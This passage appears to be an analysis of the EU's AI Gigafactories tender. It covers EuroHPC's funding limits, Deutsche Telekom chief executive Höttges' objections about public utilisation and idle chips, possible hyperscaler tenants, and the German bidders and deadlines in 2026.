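The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, which the member states and the European Parliament have yet to agree on. EuroHPC's contracts commit the EU only to the first phase. Before the second phase can begin, the EU also needs a successor to EuroHPC, a new financing decision and money in its annual budgets, and the consortium must meet its targets.

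Another rule could keep the EU's spending well below €5 billion. In each phase, EuroHPC may spend at most 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion, a large gigafactory would therefore have to buy €5.9 billion of equipment, more than the €4 to 5 billion EuroHPC gives as the minimum for an entire project.

Munich's expansion gives a rough idea of how much EU funding a smaller gigafactory would receive. At €67,000 per B300, including its share of other equipment, 33,000 of them would cost about €2.2 billion, and 17% of that is €380 million. On this basis, seven sites of the minimum size would get about €2.3 billion from the EU, less than half the maximum. Bidders have a reason to build more than the minimum, because larger sites score more points in the ranking, up to 100,000 H100-equivalents in the medium class and 200,000 in the large one.

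The German companies had complained about the money before the tender came out. Ionos chief executive Achim Weiß said that if there were only €4 billion for five gigafactories, "the project is dead", according to osna.fm's *German IT Leaders Cast Doubt on AI Gigafactory Plans Amid Funding Gap*. That is €800 million each. If he meant EU money alone, the tender offers less, an average of about €710 million at most, although the member states must at least match that.

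### Höttges' arithmetic

Telekom's chief executive raised two more specific objections on 9 November 2026, the day he announced the expansion in Munich. Bernhard reports that Höttges was "somewhat disappointed" by the tender. Höttges said the original idea had been 30 to 35% utilisation, but this applied only to the computing part, so public customers would fill at most 10 to 15% of a gigafactory. He also said that operators had to keep 60% of the capacity available for the public sector, which would leave expensive chips idle. Telekom's investors could not currently finance that. Finding a site and electricity was not holding the project back.

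The 10 to 15% figure stands up well. The 30 to 35% must be the EU's 17% plus the member states' 17%, which is a share of the cost of the equipment and not of the hours that a customer can buy. With the prices used above for Munich, the conversion looks like this:

1. A B300 with its share of other equipment costs about €67,000. The EU and the member states together spend 34% of that on computing time, or about €22,800 per chip.
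2. Five years have 43,800 hours. At the B200 prices of €3.50 to €5 an hour, a chip could bring in €153,000 to €219,000 if customers paid for every hour.
3. The public purchases therefore fill between 10 and 15% of the time.

A bigger discount for public customers would raise this percentage but wouldn't help the operator, because the amount of money stays the same. The public contribution also doesn't grow with the operator's other costs. The 17% limit excludes the building, electricity and staff, and IONOS warned in its *Bewertung*, a comment on the draft law, that a gigafactory's running costs would clearly exceed its construction costs in the medium term.

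It is less clear that 10 to 15% is too little, because EuroHPC never meant to fill the gigafactories. It says industry should lead, with the public sector as a "strategic anchor customer", much as T-Systems is in the Tucherpark. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, the joint purchases are meant to support much larger private investment. A bank will lend more readily against a five-year contract with the EU than against a forecast of demand from manufacturers.

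The contract also protects the operator from falling prices, because public customers pay a price agreed in advance. If market prices fell by 20% a year from €4.50, an operator that had sold its first-phase computing time to the EU at a fixed €4 would earn about a third more from those hours than by selling them at market prices. Competition between bidders will reduce this advantage, since price makes up a quarter of the final score.

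In the second phase the operator loses some of the protection, because EuroHPC will adjust 80% of the price for inflation and for what cloud companies charge for comparable chips. If cloud prices fell by 40% and inflation added 10%, the operator would get about 27% less for the same amount of computing.

Höttges' 60% is harder to find in the tender. EuroHPC JU uses that number differently in the large class, where 60% of the computing time that the public side buys is for chips and tools that experts use to develop their own AI. The other 40% is for ready-made services, such as finished models for public authorities and small firms. In the medium class, the split is 50 to 50.

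A duty to keep 60% of a gigafactory free would also make little sense when public customers can afford 10 to 15% of it. Under the specifications, their jobs run alongside those of commercial customers. When a public customer needs one large block of chips, for instance to train a big language model, the operator has to provide it only as far as possible. Höttges may have mixed up the two figures or meant a clause in the contracts attached to the tender.

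Even so, his worry about idle chips has some basis, because an operator that wants to offer such a block at short notice must either leave chips free or interrupt someone else's work. But "as far as possible" is a much weaker obligation than a 60% reserve.

The uncertain second phase may be a better reason for investors to hesitate. A bidder for the large class needs a binding plan for 100,000 H100-equivalents, with the land and grid connection to match, but the EU has only estimated its funding for that expansion. If the next EU budget provides less than estimated for gigafactories, the consortium could be left with a site and a power connection far too large for what it has built.

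### Who would use the rest?

If public customers fill at most 15% of capacity, an operator that needs 60% to break even has to sell at least another 45% to companies. Abolhassan thinks he could fill six or seven extra floors in Munich, but even those would need only a third of the power of a full-size large gigafactory.

EuroHPC allows a gigafactory to take on a hyperscaler such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google as a large long-term customer. The customer can run its own services on its share of the chips without following the sovereignty rules that apply to the rest of the site. EuroHPC argues that this could help a gigafactory get started and cover its costs, especially in the first phase.

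Open Future, which works on digital policy, sees a contradiction here, because the companies with enough demand to make a site this large profitable are probably the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It also questions whether European firms, researchers and authorities will need so much of this kind of computing power.

The objection is serious because such contracts are already common in the industry. Open Future cites a Commission assessment that data-centre owners often lease new space to the three big American companies because they recover their investment faster that way. EuroHPC has set some limits. Bidders must present a schedule for attracting a wider range of European customers, and the rules for screening users also cover the part that a hyperscaler rents. The company in overall charge of the gigafactory must be under European control. These rules don't guarantee that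 a Bavarian machine builder will get chips when it needs them, but a half-empty gigafactory wouldn't help it for long either.

This arrangement would be familiar to Telekom, which already sells cloud services jointly with all three. But it would be awkward to advertise a gigafactory as Germany's way out of dependence on American clouds and then have one of them use a large part of it.

### One German place and several bidders

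The Munich data centre would help Telekom's application. A bidder has to show that it or its partners have run a data centre with at least five megawatts for computing in the past three years, and have earned at least €5 million from AI computing for a varied group of customers. The Industrial AI Cloud easily meets the first condition and almost certainly meets the second. This partly supports Telekom's claim in June 2025 that the industrial cloud would pave the way for a gigafactory. Polarise, which also wants to join a bid, can cite the same data centre.

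Germany is one of five countries backing the large class, along with Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, according to Agence Europe. At most three large sites can win, so at least two of the five countries will not get one unless they share a site. EuroHPC expects the seven gigafactories to be spread across at least seven countries, which leaves room for about one in Germany. A site needs money from its host country to win, and once higher-ranked bids have used up that country's budget, the country's other bids fail. The failure of the joint bid in 2025 therefore left German companies competing mainly with each other.

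The deadline for bids, originally 12 November 2026, has moved twice. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that in October EuroHPC, having received no bids, postponed it to 3 December. The lack of bids was little cause for concern, because three weeks were still left and companies rarely submit bids worth billions early.

On 5 November EuroHPC extended the medium-class deadline to 4 February 2027 but kept the large-class deadline of 3 December. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that the member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit their money. EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027, which now looks difficult for the medium class. The winners have up to 18 months from signing to open, so even a large site selected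 on schedule may not start before the second half of 2028.

It is not publicly known whether Telekom submitted a bid by 3 December. Less than four weeks earlier, it had not decided whether to invest, and the Bayerische Staatszeitung reported that the decision would depend on workable financial conditions. Höttges said that if Telekom built a gigafactory, it would be in Bavaria and could draw more than 100 megawatts. He added that Germany absolutely needed one or more gigafactories, while Telekom did not need one but wanted to build one if it could make money from it. EuroHPC treats bids as confidential, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean that Telekom stayed out. If Telekom did stay out, the February deadline would help it only if Germany also funded a medium site.

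One of Telekom's rivals may have lost two partners. *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported on 4 December, citing Handelsblatt, that Ionos and the telecoms company Vodafone were leaving Hochtief's consortium. Hochtief can still build a data centre, but Ionos was supposed to bring the experience of running a cloud. Bidders may not change a bid after the 3 December deadline, so Hochtief could have applied with somebody else if the two left before then, but a bid that relied on them would be at risk if they left afterwards.
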